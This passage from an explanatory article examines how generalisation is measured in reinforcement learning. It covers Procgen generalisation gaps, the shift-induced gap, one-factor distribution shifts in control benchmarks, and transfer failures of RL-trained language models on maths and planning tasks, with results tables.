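In the earlier tests of LEEP and ExpGen, ordinary PPO agents scored 2.8 and 2.4 on Heist, about as much as random actions earned in Keshari's test. ExpGen scored 7.4, well above that. The comparison is rough because the test conditions may have differed.

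Random play is also a low standard. The score of an agent trained without seeing the screen is a stricter one. In Dodgeball, the sampled return of 1.09 is above the return from random actions but below the 1.5 that such an agent scores.

### What longer training does to the gap

Keshari trained agents for longer, 25 million steps, on three of the games. The gap grew in all of them.

| Game | Training return | Unseen return | Gap |
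|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 18.12 → 29.98 | 18.35 → 27.87 | −0.23 → 2.11 |
| FruitBot | 24.10 → 26.88 | 22.89 → 20.96 | 1.22 → 5.92 |
| Heist | 4.42 → 6.94 | 2.88 → 3.00 | 1.54 → 3.94 |

In StarPilot, the wider gap came with much better play on unseen levels. In FruitBot, unseen return fell as training return rose, the usual sign of overfitting. In Heist, the agents finished with nearly twice the random baseline on the training levels but did no better than chance on new ones, so what they learned seems specific to the training levels. The longer runs also used 256 copies of the game in parallel instead of 16, so the extra steps may not be the only cause.

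A gap can appear without any learning. Random actions earned 3.54 on Heist's training levels and 3.15 on the unseen ones, a gap of 0.39. The difference could be due to chance, or the training levels may have been slightly easier.

### The shift-induced gap

Some methods generate extra training levels, and an agent may then become good at levels unlike the ones it will meet. The generalisation gap may not show this failure at all.

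Garcin and colleagues demonstrated the problem in Minigrid, a grid world where the agent sees only the tiles around it and has to find a goal. They made 512 training levels in which green moss is more common near the goal and lava is more common far from it, so the best policy is to search where there is more moss. ACCEL, an existing method, doesn't use these levels. It builds its own by random edits, which don't preserve the link between moss and the goal.

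To measure the resulting loss, they defined the shift-induced gap. Let $L$ be the original set of levels, $p(i)$ the share of training spent on level $i$, and $J_i(\pi)$ the policy's return there. Then

$$\text{ShiftGap}(\pi) = \sum_i p(i)\, J_i(\pi) - \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{i \in L} J_i(\pi)$$

The first term is the average return on the levels the agent trained on, and the second is its average return on the original levels. The table compares four ways of choosing training levels.

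| Method | Original levels | Unseen levels | Gap | Shift-induced gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original levels, equal chances | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| ACCEL | 0.27 | 0.29 | −0.02 | 0.66 |
| VAE-DRED | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

ACCEL's ordinary gap looks excellent, but its agents scored badly on the original levels and on unseen levels of the same kind. Adding the shift-induced gap to their score on the original levels gives about 0.93 on ACCEL's own levels, which shows that the agents had learned to solve a different set of problems.

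VAE-DRED, the method Garcin and colleagues propose, trains a generative model on the 512 levels and uses it to produce similar new ones. VAE-DRED narrowed the gap, almost entirely by raising the test score, whereas domain randomisation and ACCEL closed it by scoring badly on both the training and test sets.

A shifted training distribution can also hide the effect of adding levels. In Miner, when agents trained more often on poorly predicted levels, a larger training set narrowed the gap only because scores on the training levels fell.

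The shift-induced gap requires scores that are comparable across levels. Otherwise, an agent that trained mostly on easy levels would seem to have suffered a shift. The gap also compares only levels available in training, so it would be zero for the first traffic controller, which trained on a single demand pattern, however badly that controller did on other patterns.

### Changing one part of the system at a time

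A single gap doesn't show which kinds of change a policy can handle. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) recommends changing one of five parts of the interaction between policy and environment at a time: the starting state, the observations, the dynamics, the rewards or the way a computer turns the policy into actions. The last can change if, for example, the policy runs at lower numerical precision.

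They recalculated results from two earlier benchmarks. In one, a PPO policy learned to control the simulated Half-Cheetah robot without noise and was then tested with noise in either its observations or its actions. Action noise counts as a change in dynamics because it is added after the policy has chosen an action.

| Noise in the test | Return | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,751 | |
| Observations, 0.10 | 901 | 84% |
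| Observations, 0.15 | 616 | 89% |
| Actions, 0.10 | 3,790 | 34% |
| Actions, 0.15 | 3,072 | 47% |

The policy lost far more from noisy observations. However, noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 may not be equally severe in both cases, so the figures don't prove that observations matter more in general.

Policies trained with noisy rewards and tested without noise scored 18% and 10% more than the policy trained without noise. These reward figures compare separately trained policies, so they don't measure how much one policy loses when its rewards change.

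In the other benchmark, changing one part at a time reversed the ranking of two methods. The table gives success rates on Adroit, a set of simulated robot-hand tasks, under the harder version of each change. Wibowo and colleagues estimated the training figures from published graphs.

| Method | Training | New colours | Moving background and lights | New camera position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGQN | 89% | 32% | 32% | 51% |
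| PIE-G | 86% | 60% | 56% | 16% |

PIE-G averages higher over the three changes, 44% compared with 38%, but it would be the wrong choice for a robot whose camera might move.

The label for a change depends partly on definitions. Wibowo and colleagues count new colours as a change in the starting state and moving lights as a change in dynamics, whereas Kirk and colleagues treat colours as part of the observation. Reporting exactly what changed is therefore more useful than labelling it.

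Wibowo and colleagues also ran their own experiment on a grid of 900 squares, changing one part of the environment after 250 episodes and letting the agents continue to learn. After a change in dynamics, DQN's average success rate fell from 96% to 80%, and PPO's fell from 73% to 46%. After a change in observations, DQN's fell to 44% and PPO's rose slightly. These figures combine the initial effect of the change with later recovery, so they don't measure zero-shot transfer.

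Their separate measure of immediate loss doesn't solve this problem. It compares the success rate just before the change with the rate one episode later, but each rate is an average over the previous 50 episodes, so one episode can change the rate by at most two percentage points, even if the agent now fails every time.

*Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) proposes a way to rank agents that doesn't rely on comparing returns. The method trains a neural network, called a certificate, on expert demonstrations to meet certain conditions, then ranks agents by how often those conditions fail for them. In the paper's continuous-control experiments, agents with fewer violations were also better at solving unseen tasks.

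### Evidence from language models

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on questions whose answers a program can check. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether held-out questions of this kind really test generalisation.

Their measure is not the usual gap. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another directly on its test questions, then gave both copies the test questions. If $P_{\text{test}}$ and $P_{\text{train}}$ are the scores of the copies trained on the test and training questions, the measure is

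$$\frac{P_{\text{test}} - P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{test}}}$$

They did the same with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. The table gives accuracy on the test questions for the larger of two models, which has 7 billion parameters. The first three benchmarks contain mathematics problems, and HeadQA covers healthcare.

| Benchmark | No extra training | RL, training questions | RL, test questions | Fine-tuning, training questions | Fine-tuning, test questions |
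|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | 42.0% | 64.2% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 75.4% | 79.0% |
| DeepScaler | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 23.5% | 36.8% |
| HeadQA | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 35.5% | 52.2% |

Across both models, the measure ranged from −0.8% to 1.1% after reinforcement learning and from 4.7% to 36.0% after supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks no longer test generalisation well, since even training on the test questions gives no advantage.

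The near-zero figures can also be read more favourably, as a sign of good transfer between questions from the same source. A model that had memorised the test questions would score close to 100% on them, as CoinRun agents do on a small set of training levels. This one scored 74% on MATH after training on the test questions, so reinforcement learning apparently taught it much the same skills from either set. This result is not evidence of how well those skills transfer to questions from a different source.

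The fine-tuning results are harder to interpret. Fine-tuning mostly made the models worse, even on questions they had trained on, so the large gaps are partly differences between two models that fine-tuning had made worse. On HeadQA, each model's score after fine-tuning on the test questions is also identical to its score before fine-tuning, which may be an error in the table.

#### Questions from further away

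Chen and colleagues then tested for distribution shift directly. They trained models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on five groups of 80 problems, each less similar to the training problems than the last. In the most similar group, the larger model scored 7.25 points higher than before training. The gain shrank as similarity fell, and in the least similar group the model scored 2.5 points lower than before training. That loss is only two problems out of 80, so the steady decline is better evidence of distribution shift than the loss in the last group.

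Nearly equal average scores hid a difference between models trained only on hard mathematics problems, which did well on easier ones, and models trained on easy problems, which struggled with hard ones. Similarly, training the simulated spacecraft with weak engines carried over to strong ones.

In the final test, the researchers replaced a rule of mathematics with a false one and asked two models to follow it. If addition comes before multiplication, for example, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the larger model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the smaller. Both had been trained with reinforcement learning, so the test doesn't show whether that training caused the drop.

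#### No valid plans in new domains

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, found a much sharper failure. They fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion parameters on planning problems from ten domains, such as loading ferries and parking cars. The model produced valid plans for 82.9% of new problems from those domains and for none of the 500 problems from two other domains.

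Reinforcement learning, with a program that checks plans supplying the reward, reached its plateau in about half as many passes through the data, but the score in the new domains stayed at zero. Each plan had to pass every check to count, so the score can't distinguish a nearly correct plan from one that is entirely wrong. The results also come from single runs with greedy evaluation. The model seems to have relied on familiar wording, because a version trained with arbitrary symbols in place of meaningful names did much worse.

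#### What carries over to control tasks

As in control tasks, a high score on new problems from the training source did not guarantee a high score elsewhere. Unlike the control policies, however, the language models had already been trained on large amounts of text, so a held-out question may not be entirely new to them, and a fair baseline is the model's score before this training instead of the score from random actions. A mathematics problem also doesn't change in response to the model's answer, whereas a bad decision at a traffic light leaves a longer queue for the next decision. Both studies used small models, so their scores are little evidence of what much larger ones can do.

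The failures also differ from the traffic controller's in the information the model received. The change in demand was not an input to the controller, whereas the planning model received a full description of each new domain, including its actions and their effects, and the mathematics models received the altered rule. In control-task terms, these models had the context as an input and failed to use it.
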